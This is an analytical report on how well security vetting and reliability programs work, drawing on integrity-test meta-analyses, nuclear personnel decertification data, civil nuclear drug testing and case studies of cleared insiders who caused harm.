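Private employers have a stronger reason than governments to find out whether screening works, because employee theft is common and they can count it. Many have used integrity tests. Some ask directly about past thefts and attitudes toward stealing, while others measure personality traits such as conscientiousness.

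The evidence is plentiful and disputed. In 1993 the psychologists Deniz Ones, Chockalingam Viswesvaran and Frank Schmidt combined 665 correlations covering more than 576,000 data points. They estimated that integrity tests correlate at 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance, and concluded that the tests also predict theft, absenteeism and disciplinary trouble. In 2012 Chad Van Iddekinge and colleagues did a similar analysis of 104 studies that met stricter standards. They estimated a correlation of 0.15 with job performance, much lower than the 1993 estimate, and 0.32 with counterproductive behavior at work.

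Part of the difference seems to come from who did the research. In the 2012 analysis, the average correlation with job performance was 0.27 in studies by companies that publish the tests and 0.12 in independent studies. How misconduct was measured made an even larger difference. The correlation with counterproductive behavior was 0.42 when employees reported their own misdeeds and 0.15 when researchers used employers' records. Ones and her colleagues replied that the 2012 analysis had understated the tests' value, and objected to its choice of studies and its statistical corrections.

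Employers' records miss most thefts, which lowers the correlation. Self-reports inflate it, because a person frank enough to admit to stealing on the test will probably admit to it again in the survey, and the two answers will agree even if the test has predicted nothing. For vetting, the lower figure, from employers' records, is probably the safer guide. An agency worries most about people who conceal what they do, and someone planning to sell secrets has a strong motive to give answers that sound honest.

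The ODNI review found that people with low self-control, conscientiousness and emotional stability are more likely to commit crimes and to behave badly at work. They probably also commit more security violations, especially careless ones. Espionage may be different, because an effective spy has to be patient, organized and calm under questioning, and could easily pass a test that rewards those traits.

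### Do adjudicators agree?

Consistency is a fair test of a clearance decision if the decision is treated as a verdict. Carney and Marshall-Mies (2000) examined consistency for PERSEREC in *Adjudicative Guidelines and Investigative Standards in the Department of Defense*, after the department adopted new guidelines. They questioned about 300 adjudicators, administrative judges and appeal board members, who found the guidelines generally clear and adequate. Respondents gave the highest ratings to the guidelines on money, crime, alcohol and drugs, and the lowest to those on foreign preference, mental disorders, outside activities and misuse of computers.

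The researchers then gave 15 senior adjudicators the same 13 cases, one for each guideline, with identifying details removed. They had picked complicated cases to make disagreement more likely. Each adjudicator recommended granting or denying the clearance without consulting the others, and they agreed 81 percent of the time. On the nine cases with an available official decision, their recommendations matched it only 62 percent of the time.

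These figures are less impressive when compared with chance. With only two possible answers, coin tosses would match the official decision half the time, so 62 percent is not much of an improvement. Nine hard cases are too few to draw much of a conclusion from about the whole system, and adjudicators probably agree far more often on easy files. But that would not be much of an achievement either, because two adjudicators who each approved a random 99 percent of applicants would agree on about 98 percent of them.

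The gap between 81 and 62 percent suggests that the senior adjudicators shared a view of these cases that differed from the official one. Carney and Marshall-Mies suspected that outcomes vary when the facts don't fit the guidelines neatly, and that officials at different levels of review apply the guidelines differently. If so, the result for an applicant with a difficult file may depend a good deal on who reviews it. Carney and Marshall-Mies recommended a proper study of consistency across the department.

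Software removes some of that luck. PERSEREC's *Past Achievements* describes a 2009 automated method for Secret clearances, which PERSEREC based on government policy and the practice of expert adjudicators. The software searches an investigation for adverse information and can approve the case without human review if it finds none. The army ran a pilot from November 2008 and then adopted the system fully for its Secret cases. According to ClearanceJobs' *Security Clearance News* (2010), the software approved about 32 percent of them.

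Designers of adjudication software can check it by comparing its decisions with those of human adjudicators. Close agreement is a good reason to let the software handle simple files, but it is not evidence that the people the software approves will keep secrets. Suppose every adjudicator refused applicants with foreign-born spouses, and the software learned to do the same. They would agree perfectly, and nobody would know whether such applicants were more dangerous than others. If adjudicators give too much weight to some factor, the software will repeat their mistake quickly and in every case.

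### Why the direct test is so hard

Better funding alone would not produce the study that Kehoe and colleagues looked for, because an agency learns how people behave only after it admits them. Suppose it screens 1,000 applicants, rejects 100, and later catches 3 offenders among the 900 it admitted. The agency cannot tell from its records whether 20 of the rejected applicants would have offended, which would mean the screen worked very well, or none would have, which would mean it denied 100 people a job for nothing.

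Selection also makes a good screen look weak. If an agency rejects everyone with severe debts, the people left to study have mild debts or none, and debt will predict little about their behavior. Statisticians call this restriction of range, and they can correct for it if they know enough about the people who were rejected. Crawford and Trent could not, because they had no accurate estimate of how much the services' own prescreening had narrowed their sample. Their questionnaire predicted issue cases least well in the air force, the only service that already used psychological tests for prescreening, which restriction of range may partly explain.

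Formal rejections are rare. According to Carney and Marshall-Mies, the Defense Department issued 308,495 Confidential, Secret and Top Secret clearances in 1998 and denied 890. In another 14,703 cases, the department found disqualifying factors but never finished its decision because the person was no longer under its authority. Some of these people already had clearances or special access. A researcher looking for people who failed vetting would have to start with this larger group, and would have trouble finding out what became of them.

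The rarity of offenses also makes it hard to tell whether a screening test works. Suppose a researcher follows 10,000 cleared people and 3 of them betray secrets. A worthless test that flags 16 percent of people at random would flag at least 2 of the 3 about 7 percent of the time. To meet the usual standard of less than a 5 percent chance of a fluke, the test would have to flag all 3. A good test, one that catches 80 percent of betrayers, would flag all 3 only about half the time, so the study could easily miss a real effect even after following 10,000 people for their entire careers.

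Studies count undetected offenders as reliable employees, which can make a test look worse or better than it is. If 10 of the 10,000 are spies and 7 are never discovered, the researcher counts those 7 as loyal, and a test that correctly flagged them is scored as having produced 7 false positives. But if security officers watch people with debts more closely than others, they will catch a larger share of the spies who have debts, and debt will seem to predict spying better than it does.

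Successful intervention causes a similar confusion. An adjudicator who sees that an applicant is heading for trouble may approve him on condition that he gets counseling. If the counseling works, the applicant serves without incident and the original concern looks like a false alarm.

An agency could settle much of this by admitting a random sample of applicants regardless of their screening results. Officials are unlikely to approve that for Top Secret work or nuclear weapons, understandably. A more acceptable method would use the disagreement among adjudicators. If files are assigned more or less at random, and some adjudicators approve borderline cases that others would refuse, then some people have been admitted only because their files happened to go to a lenient adjudicator. A researcher could compare the later records of people whose files went to lenient and to strict adjudicators.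 A clearly higher rate of trouble in the lenient group would show that the stricter decisions had prevented some trouble.

The method needs many cases and good central records of security violations. Crawford and Trent found no such records when they looked in 1987. The method would also work only for fairly common problems, such as careless handling of documents, drunk driving or early discharge, and not for spying, which is too rare to study this way.

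## What program records of removals show

Agencies rarely learn how rejected applicants would have behaved, but they do count the people they admit and later remove. *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles sixteen years of these counts for the US nuclear program from the Defense Department's annual reports.

### Sixteen years of decertifications

The counts cover people who lost their certification for nuclear duty, not those whom a commander suspended for a few weeks and then returned to work.

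| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period the department decertified 66,133 people, an average of about 4 percent of the force each year. The share of people who eventually lost their certification was higher, because most served for more than a year. In his 1986 paper, Abrams calculated that if everyone had served four years, the removals from 1975 to 1984 would have amounted to 18 percent of everyone who passed through the program. The same method gives about 11 percent at the 1990 rate.

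The causes break down as follows:

| Cause | Decertified, 1975–1990 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, civil conviction or contempt for authority | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

These causes add up to 66,133, as do the yearly counts, so the article's printed total of 66,503 is probably an error. The figure for poor attitude covers only 1978 to 1989, so in the other years officials either removed nobody for that reason or recorded those cases under another heading.

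### Why the rate fell

The rate stayed between 4.2 and 5.0 percent until 1983 and then almost halved in three years. Abrams found no evidence that monitoring had become lax. He considered whether better initial screening was keeping unsuitable people out, but thought the most important cause was the drug testing that the military introduced in 1981, together with a "zero tolerance" policy.

Several facts support him. Decertifications for drugs fell considerably, both in number and as a share of the total. Among service members aged 18 to 25, the share who reported using drugs in the previous month fell from nearly 40 percent in 1980 to about 14 percent in 1985. Earlier surveys had found similar levels of use among civilians of the same age, but the civilian figure in 1985 was 29 percent, so a general decline in drug use can't explain the whole drop among service members. Some of the drop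 may reflect more cautious survey answers, since admitting drug use had become more dangerous to a military career.

The timing fits less well, because testing began in 1981 but the decertification rate was still 4.9 percent in 1983. Testing may at first keep removals high by catching people who already use drugs, and only later discourage others from starting.

The changing makeup of the force is another possible explanation, but most of the program's shrinkage came too late to explain the fall in the rate. The program shrank partly because automated surveillance reduced the need for guards, and if the guards were younger than average and used more drugs, their departure would have lowered the rate. Between 1983 and 1986, however, the program lost only 7 percent of its people while the rate dropped from 4.9 to 2.6 percent. Over the next four years it lost almost a third of its people, and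 the rate rose slightly.

Drug testing doesn't explain the whole decline. Annual removals for psychiatric and behavioral problems also fell, from about 1.0 percent of people in the program in 1975 to 0.8 percent in 1990, which accounts for a little under a fifth of the overall drop. Healthier recruits could have caused this, as could commanders who had become less willing to act or people who had become better at hiding their problems. These problems still rose from about 24 to 27 percent of decertifications, because total decertifications fell faster.

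Alcohol followed the opposite pattern. Average drinking in the military fell by about 35 percent between 1980 and 1988, yet the nuclear program removed more people for alcohol abuse even as it shrank. Abrams reports that alcohol dependence stayed roughly constant, so the most likely explanation is that commanders became stricter. This counts against the idea that enforcement had grown lax everywhere. It also means that a change in the removal rate can reflect how strictly commanders enforce the rules as easily as how their personnel behave.

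### The estimate of 1,900 unstable people

According to the 1990 figures, the program found and removed 1,900 people over a whole year. Abrams treated this annual total as the number present on a given day, so the figures do not support his conclusion that the nuclear force still contained, on average, "at least 1,900 unstable individuals" at any one time.

To get from one number to the other, he would have needed to know how long these people worked with nuclear weapons after they became unreliable. If commanders took three months on average to find and remove them, about 475 would have been on duty on a typical day (1,900 × 3/12). If it took two years, there would have been 3,800. His figure is right only if the average was one year. Some of the 1,900 also lost their certification for negligence or a poor attitude, neither of which necessarily makes a person unstable.

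None of these numbers includes the people the program never found. If it caught half of all unreliable people, it missed another 1,900, and if it caught a tenth, it missed 17,100. Abrams had written in 1986 that no independent evaluations of the program were available, and that perhaps only "the most blatantly unstable or unlucky" were ever caught. He may have written "at least" to allow for the people it missed, but the true number could also have been well below 1,900 if the program caught most unreliable people quickly.

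The same removal rate is compatible with very different programs. The following invented examples each have 10,000 people and 300 removals a year, which is close to the 1990 rate:

| | Mostly accurate program | Program that misses most unfit people | Program that removes mostly fit people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit people | 350 | 1,500 | 50 |
| Unfit people removed | 280 | 225 | 40 |
| Unfit people missed | 70 | 1,275 | 10 |
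| Fit people removed | 20 | 75 | 260 |
| Total removed | 300 | 300 | 300 |

The removal rate alone does not show which kind of program produced it. A fall in the rate might mean that fewer people were unfit, that supervisors were missing more unfit people, or that commanders had stopped removing people over trivial matters.

For people outside the program, Abrams cites a study of 11,000 navy enlistees, 8.7 percent of whom the navy discharged for psychiatric illness during their first enlistment. If an enlistment lasted four years, that is about 2 percent a year, roughly twice the rate at which the nuclear program removed people for psychiatric and behavioral problems. Good screening would produce a gap like this, but so would concealment, because a missile technician has more reason than a cook to hide depression, since admitting it may mean losing the job.

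### Standards that change

In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office (GAO) examined the program at four sites. Its *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992) put permanent removals at less than 4 percent a year for the previous several years, which is consistent with Abrams's figures. GAO also found that the rules gave commanders little guidance on how serious or recent a problem had to be to disqualify someone.

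A review of 54 personnel files at one site found 6 people who had used drugs before joining the military. One of them had told medical staff that he smoked marijuana 20 to 30 times in high school. His commander had certified him anyway, and the files did not record why. At the time, the Defense Department was drafting a rule that would excuse experimental use before service only if it involved marijuana-type drugs and occurred no more than six times. The man would have exceeded that limit. If the department had applied the rule to people already in the program, removals could have jumped even if nobody's behavior had gotten worse.

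Removals also depend on which problems come to a commander's attention. A Defense Department official told the auditors that reports from colleagues rarely alerted supervisors to potential problems. Unlike talk of suicide, drug use can be detected by a urine test even when everyone in a unit is hiding it. Drugs may therefore account for a large share of removals partly because drug use is easier to prove.

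### The nuclear program since 1990

Public yearly counts of decertifications like Abrams's are hard to find for the years since 1990. The air force keeps annual figures on its reliability programs, and a few numbers have become public through audits.

GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017) reports that the PRP covered 10,603 people at the end of 2016: 5,919 in the air force, 3,880 in the navy, 693 in the Marine Corps and 111 in the army. A separate air force program for armed security forces covered another 36,464 people.

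The number of people in the PRP fell from 66,510 in 1990 to 10,603 in 2016, but this overstates how much the nuclear force shrank, because the air force had moved its guards out of the PRP in February 2016. Adding the guards' program to the PRP total would overstate the size of the nuclear force, because that program applies to all air force security personnel, including those at bases with no nuclear weapons. A decertification rate for 2016 would not be directly comparable with Abrams's, because it would cover mostly operators and maintenance crews, while Abrams's also covers thousands of guards.

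Before letting its guards into the new program, the air force reviewed 3,167 security personnel who had failed to qualify for the PRP or had lost their certification. It found that 2,628 of them, or 83 percent, could now become eligible. The other 539 had to retrain for a different job or leave the service.

This does not mean that 83 percent of the original decisions were wrong. Some people had been ineligible because of an injury or illness that later healed. Others had fallen under rules that the department had since dropped, including one about poor job performance after hypnosis. The review covered only people still in the security forces, so it left out anyone the air force had already discharged for drugs or crime. The air force also had a reason to be generous, because it had been struggling to find enough guards who qualified under both programs.

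Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that everyone a reliability program removes is dangerous. Within a few years, the air force itself decided that most of this group no longer needed to be disqualified.

GAO also described how inspections had distorted decisions. Before reforms that followed a 2014 review, inspectors could fault a commander for certifying someone who had just had a routine eye examination, even if that person had done the job without trouble. Some units responded by suspending people for every medical appointment off the base, whether or not it could affect their reliability. So a count of suspensions from those years would partly reflect how often airmen saw outside doctors.

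### Removals for administrative reasons

The word "removal" poses a different problem in Energy Department records because it also covers people who left a program for administrative reasons. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001) covers an earlier program for employees who had access to large quantities of nuclear material or held other posts in which they could do unacceptable damage to national security. From 1992 through 2000, generally less than 5 percent of each year's removals were because of the employee's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most of the rest happened because people retired, their paperwork was late, or the department reclassified their jobs.

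The Energy Department's 5 percent can't be compared directly with the PRP's 3 or 4 percent, because the first is a share of removals while the second is a share of everyone in the program. If the Energy Department's program had 1,000 people and 100 left in a year, 5 of them over doubts about their reliability, the comparable rate would be 0.5 percent. A company that wanted to publish removal figures for its own staff would need to separate removals over reliability from ordinary turnover from the start, or its vetting would look far more active than it was.

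### Clearance denials and alerts

In clearance statistics, the closer equivalent of a decertification is a revocation, which also removes someone already approved. A denial is not comparable because it keeps an applicant out.

Even the denial rate depends heavily on what counts as a denial. In the Defense Department's 1998 figures, from Carney and Marshall-Mies, the rate was 0.3 percent counting only formal denials. Adding everyone who left the department's authority after officials found disqualifying factors but before they decided the case raises it to 4.8 percent. Some of those people may have left for unrelated reasons, so the proportion who in effect failed vetting lies between the two figures. The data predate both the current guidelines and continuous vetting, so they are a poor guide to today's rates.

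Continuous vetting produces a newer kind of count, such as DCSA's inventory of unresolved alerts, which tripled in the spring of 2026. Such an inventory can grow because more clearance holders are in trouble, because the system searches more databases, or because investigators fall behind. Because it includes only unresolved alerts, it can't be used to work out what share of alerts lead to someone losing a clearance.

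That share would be more useful, but it would need careful reading too, because it depends on what an agency chooses to investigate. An agency that followed up only on arrests for serious crimes and ignored missed loan payments would look efficient, since a high proportion of its investigations would end in revocation, but it would overlook people whose debts were becoming desperate. An agency that checked every missed payment would find more of those people, but a much smaller share of its alerts would lead to action.

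### Random testing at civil nuclear plants

Civil nuclear power plants offer better evidence, but only on how many people a program misses. Most of their workers are private employees, but federal rules require their employers to vet and monitor them. 10 CFR 73.56 requires a background investigation and a psychological assessment before a person may enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort. 10 CFR Part 26 covers fitness for duty. According to Lexaris' *10 CFR Part 26*, it includes disclosure of a worker's own history, inquiries before authorization, drug and alcohol tests, and continued observation of behavior.

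The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates these plants, wants reasonable assurance that workers are trustworthy, reliable and free from impairment, including fatigue. Employers therefore have to limit working hours, assess people who may be too tired to work safely, and test workers for drugs and alcohol. Employers test workers before granting access, at random, when somebody suspects a problem, after certain events, and as a follow-up to earlier violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The number of random tests each year generally has to equal half the number of people covered.

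Random tests are useful evidence because they don't depend on anyone's suspicion. Suppose a plant with 1,000 workers carries out 500 random tests and 3 come back positive. If supervisors had no suspicions about those three people, daily observation had missed them. The plant can also estimate that about 6 of its 1,000 workers would test positive at any given time. Abrams could not make this kind of estimate, because commanders mostly removed people who had already come to their attention.

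With only three positives, chance leaves a wide range of plausible totals, from about 1 to 17 users. Results from many plants over several years are more informative, and the NRC collects them. Employers must submit each year's data before March 1 of the following year, according to FindLaw's copy of the rule. The data must include the random testing rate, the drugs tested for and the cutoff levels, according to eCFR's *Fitness-for-duty program performance data*. The cutoffs matter because a laboratory that counts lower concentrations as positive will find more users among the same workers.

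The NRC then publishes a summary. Its *Summary of Fitness for Duty Program Performance Reports for Calendar Year 2014* added several years of positive test rates for individual sites, so readers can see whether a plant has a lasting problem. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory have since used data from 2016 to 2019 to develop measures for comparing programs, including separate violation rates for random and pre-access tests.

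It is important to keep those rates separate because they cover different people. Pre-access tests cover applicants, and a high positive rate among them may mean only that the plant recruits from a population in which drug use is common. Random tests cover people the plant has already admitted. A program that works well could have a high positive rate in pre-access tests and a low one in random tests.

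Random tests still miss some drug users, because some workers tamper with a sample or substitute someone else's, and because a test detects only certain substances over a limited period. A low positive rate doesn't prove that testing deterred anyone, since the workers might not have used drugs anyway. No comparable test exists for a grievance or a plan to sabotage a reactor, so random testing can't measure how many disloyal people a program misses.

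The long-run results have persuaded the NRC that it can test some people less. In June 2026 it proposed keeping the 50 percent rate for contractors, vendors and plant employees in critical safety or security jobs, but cutting it to 25 percent for other plant employees. It cited lower rates of positive results and cheating in some categories of employees. It also proposed letting plants test saliva instead of urine, which makes cheating harder because a collector can directly watch someone give the sample.

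The lower rate would save money but make drug users more likely to escape notice. If a plant draws each name at random from its whole workforce, about 61 percent of workers go untested in a given year at the 50 percent rate, compared with about 78 percent at the 25 percent rate. A regular user's chance of avoiding every random test for five years would rise from about 8 percent to 29 percent. The plant would also have half as many test results for estimating how many users it was missing.

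## Cases in which certified or cleared people did serious harm

Random drug tests can't reveal a planned murder or betrayal, so officials usually learn what vetting missed only after someone has died or secrets have leaked. Investigators then review the files and ask colleagues what they knew.

### The Bangor submarine base, 1989–90

In 1989 the Bangor submarine base in Washington State had about 1,700 nuclear weapons, most of them aboard Trident submarines, and 1,024 people certified for nuclear duty. Abrams describes four men with ties to the base, all of whom had held PRP certification, who killed themselves or other people within about a year.

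Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine, guarded the facility where the navy assembled and loaded Trident missiles. On the night of January 14, 1989, he killed himself with his rifle in a guard tower. In the preceding weeks he had spoken of suicide, stuck a needle and thread into his arms, and told people he was the reincarnation of a soldier killed in Vietnam. Abrams writes that a report of this behavior would have cost Jelly his certification. Nobody reported it, so he remained on armed guard duty.

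Shyam Drizpaul, 23, was a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan* and would have helped carry out an order to launch its missiles. In January 1990 he shot and killed two crewmates. He then grabbed a pistol from a pawnshop clerk, killed her with it, wounded her brother and killed himself. Navy investigators learned that people around him knew he drank too much, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin. None of them had told his superiors. Admiral Charles Larson, the head of the US Pacific Command, called this a "significant lapse in security".

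The PRP relies on colleagues to report such things, and Abrams doesn't explain why they kept quiet. Reporting Jelly would have meant taking away a friend's job. A sailor who claims to be an assassin may sound like a braggart. Perhaps no single person knew about all three of the drinking, the gun and the boast.

The other two men seem to have given no warning. Tommy Metcalf, 34, had the same job as Drizpaul on another submarine. In July 1989 he suffocated an elderly couple in their home after answering their advertisement. The navy reviewed his records and reportedly found nothing wrong with his screening. A month later, police arrested William Pawlyk for stabbing a man and a woman to death. Pawlyk was a commander who had served five years on a nuclear submarine and was then leading a reserve unit.

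The deaths led to reviews of the PRP at the base, in the navy and at the Pentagon, though Abrams expected no fundamental change. He wanted every candidate to have an interview about emotional stability and a standardized psychological test, neither of which the Defense Department routinely requires today. Such screening at admission might keep out some unstable recruits, but it could easily have missed Jelly, whose strange behavior apparently began only weeks before he died.

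### Exam cheating at Malmstrom

Launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana control 150 nuclear missiles. In early 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of these officers had cheated on their monthly proficiency exams. The U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014) reports that investigators substantiated allegations against 79 officers, at a base with roughly 200. The evidence of cheating went back to November 2011.

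At the center were four officers, whom PBS describes as the "librarians" of the ring. They sent answers to others by text message, and one message included a photograph of a classified answer. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* breaks down the 79 cases:

| Involvement | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Received test information | 30 |
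| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Sent answers | 4 |
| Asked for information but did not get it | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and did not report it | 5 |

No colleague exposed the ring. Agents investigating drug use found test material on officers' phones. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said things could have gone very differently if even one person had spoken up.

Most of these officers probably didn't need to cheat to pass. The passing score was 90 percent, but they felt pressure to get every question right because commanders sometimes used exam scores as the only basis for promotion. After the scandal, missile officers across the force retook the exam. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ICBM Force Retakes Nuclear Proficiency Exam* reports that 95.6 percent of 472 officers passed, about the usual rate. This fits the air force's claim that the officers were competent, though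 the pass rate at Malmstrom alone could have been lower.

It is less clear what their commanders knew. Investigators concluded that no commander took part in the cheating or knew about its specific forms. But 60.2 percent of the missile officers they surveyed agreed to some extent that squadron leaders were aware of improper behavior, according to the Associated Press' *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Another 10.4 percent declined to answer. The survey recorded officers' beliefs about their leaders, and "improper behavior" could cover more than cheating. Investigators also found evidence that instructors had taught trainees to expect help on tests once they reached their bases, so a new lieutenant might have seen cheating as normal rather than as something to report.

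The air force removed nine commanders, and the colonel in charge of the wing resigned. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who ordered the investigation, said the commanders had not known about the cheating but should have.

To find out whether officers at other missile bases had cheated, Wilson asked every missile crew member to disclose any relevant information, as the PRP already required. He heard of no cheating outside Malmstrom. Reporters at the briefing were skeptical. The same requirement had exposed nobody at Malmstrom in two years, so the lack of reports from other bases was weak evidence that officers there hadn't cheated. Investigators said they would have searched for cheating at another base if they had found evidence of it on a phone, but they found none.

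The cheating harmed mutual observation more seriously than it harmed the exam scores. Wilson said it never put the nuclear force at risk, which may be true of the scores. Three of the four officers at the center of the cheating were also under investigation for illegal drugs. A colleague who had accepted test answers from one of them would have had a strong reason not to report him for drug use, because the officer could have exposed the colleague in return.

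An argument by the political scientist Scott Sagan, which Rowan discusses in her chapter of Ahn and colleagues' collection, helps explain the silence. Launch officers live under strict discipline, isolated from the rest of society. Sagan argues that these conditions can encourage excessive loyalty and secrecy, and sometimes lead people to cover up safety problems to protect the institution. If he is right, some of the training meant to make launch officers dependable also makes them less likely to report one another.

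### The drug ring at F.E. Warren

F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming is responsible for a third of the country's land-based nuclear missiles. In 2015 and 2016, a group of airmen there, most of them guards, took LSD, cocaine and ecstasy while off duty. According to the Associated Press' *Security Troops At Nuclear Missile Base Took LSD*, the air force disciplined 14 people, and courts-martial convicted six of them of using or distributing LSD. It isn't clear how many were in the Personnel Reliability Program, because the air force moved its guards to a separate program in February 2016.

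Standard drug tests could not have detected the LSD. The Pentagon had dropped it from the tests in December 2006, after laboratories found only four positive samples among 2.1 million in three years. The decision saved money, but it meant the tests would not show any later increase in LSD use. The airmen's cocaine and ecstasy use was easier to detect, although a urine test can usually detect either drug for only a few days after use.

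The people who knew about the drug use were mostly users themselves, along with some civilians who joined them. The alleged leader, Nickolos Harris, had told the group not to post anything on social media. In March 2016, one member posted a video of himself smoking marijuana, which alerted investigators to the group.

Another member, Kyle Morrison, testified that he had used LSD in high school and that his recruiter had told him to lie about it. The recruiter allegedly said that such lies were normal in the air force. The PRP's flashback rule permanently excludes anyone who admits to past LSD use, so an applicant with Morrison's history gains nothing by being honest unless he expects investigators to find out anyway.

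Nobody accused these airmen of taking drugs on duty, and they never had to respond to an attack. An air force spokesman said that multiple checks keep people from reporting for duty under the influence. But Morrison admitted that he could not have responded to a nuclear security emergency while on LSD. A month before the investigation became public, the deputy defense secretary visited the base to check on reforms in the missile force. He watched Harris's squadron demonstrate how to recapture a missile silo and noticed nothing wrong.

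### Bruce Ivins and the anthrax letters

In the fall of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores that killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the army's biodefense laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had mailed the letters and acted alone. Ivins had a security clearance and access to anthrax at the laboratory. He died of an overdose in 2008, after learning that prosecutors planned to indict him, so no court tried the case.

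In 2009 a federal judge authorized a panel to study Ivins's psychiatric records and recommend ways to prevent future attacks. CBS News reports that its nine members included psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two officials of the American Red Cross, where Ivins had volunteered. In 2011 the panel concluded that his decades of mental problems should have kept him from getting a clearance or working with dangerous pathogens, according to Lawfare.

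The panel blamed Ivins for not disclosing his mental illness on medical forms and the army for not following up on his troubling behavior, The Washington Times (2011) reported. Good Morning America quotes the panel as writing that information about his disqualifying behavior was "readily available in the medical record" if anyone had pursued it.

Controls on the pathogen were also loose. The National Academies notes that in 2001 the federal government had no systematic record of which laboratories possessed anthrax. Even with better vetting of one scientist, the government would still not have known who else had it.

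Some of Ivins's colleagues defended him, and some members of Congress did not believe he was solely responsible. The Arizona Daily Star points out that nobody has produced clear forensic evidence that he mailed the letters from Princeton, New Jersey. A scientific review concluded that the FBI had overstated the genetic evidence linking the mailed anthrax to a flask in his laboratory. According to NPR (2011), the reviewers said the scientific evidence alone could not prove he did it.

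The behavioral panel thought his psychiatric history added considerable circumstantial evidence against him. That history deserves little weight by itself, because very few people with a troubled psychiatric history ever attack anyone. The panel was also not fully independent, since the Justice Department had asked for the review and the chairman was a longtime FBI consultant.

Ivins's guilt is in doubt, and if he was innocent, keeping him away from anthrax would not have prevented the attacks. But the case would still show a failure of vetting, because the army gave him access to deadly pathogens without reading medical records that, in the panel's view, disqualified him.

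### Spies, leakers and a gunman with clearances

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, including the names of Soviet citizens who were spying for the United States. Moscow executed about ten of them. Ames passed polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. Colleagues knew that he drank heavily and had paid $540,000 in cash for a house despite his government salary. One of them raised concerns about his spending in 1989, but CIA investigators gave the matter low priority and accepted a story that his wife's family was rich. The FBI did not arrest him until 1994. Passing the polygraph probably made his wealth seem less suspicious than it should have. The National Research Council later warned about this kind of false reassurance.

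In 2013, Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency (NSA) contractor who had previously worked for the CIA, gave journalists a large number of Top Secret documents. Clearances are supposed to prevent such disclosures, though many people think he did a public service by exposing mass surveillance. According to *Improving Scrutiny of Applicants for Top Secret / SCI Clearances* (Brickfield, 2014), Snowden left the CIA unhappy with its operations and already considering exposing them. The government reinvestigated him in 2011, but officials who later reviewed that investigation said it had not provided "a comprehensive picture of Mr. Snowden".

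The CIA and the NSA both require psychological evaluations of staff hires, but Snowden avoided a second evaluation by returning as a contractor. Brickfield, a physician, argues for wider psychological screening of applicants for the most sensitive clearances, citing its apparent success in police hiring. This would close the contractor loophole, but it might not have stopped Snowden. He objected to what the agencies were doing, and a psychologist has no reason to diagnose that as a disorder. Interviews with his former CIA colleagues seem more likely to have revealed his discontent, provided he had told any of them.

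Aaron Alexis, a navy contractor with a Secret clearance, killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard on September 16, 2013. Seattle police had arrested him in 2004 for shooting out the tires of a car, but the background report that adjudicators received did not mention a gun. In August 2013 he told Rhode Island police that he was hearing voices and that people were using a microwave machine to keep him awake. The police informed the nearby naval station. His employer withdrew his access for a few days, then restored it without telling the Defense Department about his behavior. Nobody with the authority to suspend his clearance acted on these warning signs.

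Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, maintained computer networks for an intelligence unit and had a Top Secret clearance. He posted classified documents, some of them about the war in Ukraine, in an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that the air force inspector general found that people in Teixeira's unit knew he was looking at intelligence but did not respond properly. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was sharing it. Some members of the unit deliberately left details out of their reports because they feared that security officials would overreact. They may have thought they were protecting a curious young airman from excessive punishment. The air force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels (MPR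 News, *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members in wake of Discord intel leak*, 2023).

People who look for insider threats can become threats themselves. In May 2025 the FBI arrested Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist with a Top Secret clearance who worked in the Defense Intelligence Agency's insider threat division. Prosecutors accused him of trying to give classified information to a friendly foreign government because he disagreed with the Trump administration. He had allegedly copied the material by hand, which software that monitors downloads would not detect. The FBI had received a tip about his offer, and the person who collected the material was working for the bureau.

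### What went wrong in each case

These cases have different causes, and the same remedy would not work for all of them.

| Main cause | Cases | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| People did not pass on what they knew | Jelly, Drizpaul, Alexis, Teixeira | Reporting that costs the reporter and the colleague less |
| Officials discounted a warning or did not pursue it | Ames, Ivins | An investigator who must resolve each concern |
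| The person changed after admission | Snowden, Laatsch | Continued observation, and tighter limits on what one person can reach |
| The record was clean | Metcalf, Pawlyk | Locks and a second person |
| A group shared the misconduct | Malmstrom, F.E. Warren | Random tests and outside investigators |

Some of these cases could go in more than one row. Jelly changed after the Marines admitted him, but his friends noticed, so the more useful question is why they didn't report it. Ivins hid his illness, but his medical records described it. Metcalf may also have shown warning signs that nobody mentioned to the navy.

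In eight of the twelve cases, somebody besides the offender had seen a reason for concern. This suggests that institutions could often gain more by using information their people already have than by collecting more. In Drizpaul's case, for example, a longer questionnaire would have added little to what his shipmates could have told his captain.

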